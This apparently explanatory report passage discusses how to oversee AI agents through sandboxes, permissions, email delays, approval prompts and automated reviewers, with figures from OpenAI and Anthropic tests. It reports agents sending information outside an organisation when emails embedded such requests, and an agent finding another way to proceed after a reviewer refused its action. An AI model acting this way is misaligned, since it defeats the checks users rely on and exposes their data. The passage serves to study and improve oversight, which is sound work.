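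Sandboxes can remove the need for people to review most of an agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Containers and virtual machines, which isolate an agent from the rest of a computer, work on the same principle. Setting them up takes effort, because someone has to decide which files and websites each task needs. A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm from actions it allows, so an agent with permission to edit a report can still falsify it.

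Permissions can also be too coarse to separate good actions from bad ones. A limit on outside recipients would have let the resignation letter through. A drafts-only setting would have stopped it, but the worker would then have had to send every message.

A delay takes less effort from the user. In the condition for preventing harm, holding each email for ten minutes raises $T_{\text{harm}}$ from a fraction of a second to 600 seconds. The worker can then notice the letter in the outbox, but only if they look there within those ten minutes. Holding the email until they have looked guarantees them that chance, but this is an approval prompt, and they may approve the email without reading it.

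Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests deciding where such protections belong by weighing how serious an action's consequences could be, whether the action can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's tools and memory give it. The paper classes sending messages, transferring money and deleting data as irreversible. By that standard, sending an email needs much more protection than drafting the same text.

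The closest equivalent in a car is the automatic safe stop that United Nations rules require when a driver ignores a takeover request or repeated attention warnings. The driver's failure to respond triggers the stop, so the car doesn't have to identify what has gone wrong. But a hijack won't trigger the stop if the driver is watching the road and the car has issued no request.

Emergency braking covers some of those cases without having to detect the attack, because it only has to detect the obstacle. It must, however, work independently of the software that reads signs. Volvo's system, which Uber had disabled, would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. But emergency braking would not help with a wrong exit or a turn into an empty street. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous, as the false alarm in front of a truck showed in the German simulator study.

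### The decisions that remain

Someone still has to set the limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants emails that combined a request the user had authorised with another that would have sent information outside the organisation. With no explicit rule about outside messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent one in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that such messages needed their approval, GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of scenarios and the other two models sent none. One sentence from the user, written before the work began, prevented most of the violations without requiring the user to be alert when the email arrived.

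People's second job is to answer the few questions the software passes to them. In OpenAI's sample, 720 actions would have needed approval in manual mode. The automated reviewer refused seven, the agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases, and three reached the user. Hossain's volunteers took about 33 seconds to read the best approval prompt. At that pace, reading 720 prompts would take more than six and a half hours, while reading three would take less than two minutes.

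Even if users see fewer prompts, most of them may be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 89% of those while blocking 0.4% of the rest. Fewer than one in five of its blocks would be justified. Users who see mostly false alarms may learn to overrule the reviewer by habit, much as they learned to click "approve". OpenAI partly guards against this. A user can approve one retry of a specific action that Auto-review has refused, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

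Users also choose to review some actions themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. One goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent comments on another team's code. Another, Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, checks each step himself when the agent is changing live systems, and said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so the interviews don't show how common such caution is. But Partnership on AI would class most of the actions these engineers review themselves as high-stakes or irreversible.

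Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its tests support letting software handle routine commands, but they don't show that ordinary users would review the high-stakes ones well. The testers who reviewed actions themselves approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The advice relies on people reading a rare, important request more carefully than a routine one and having enough evidence to judge it.

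In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams, although its published tests cover only Claude Code. Programmers can usually tell which commands touch a live system, but people who use an agent for office work have to decide before it acts which emails, payments and shared files are high-stakes.
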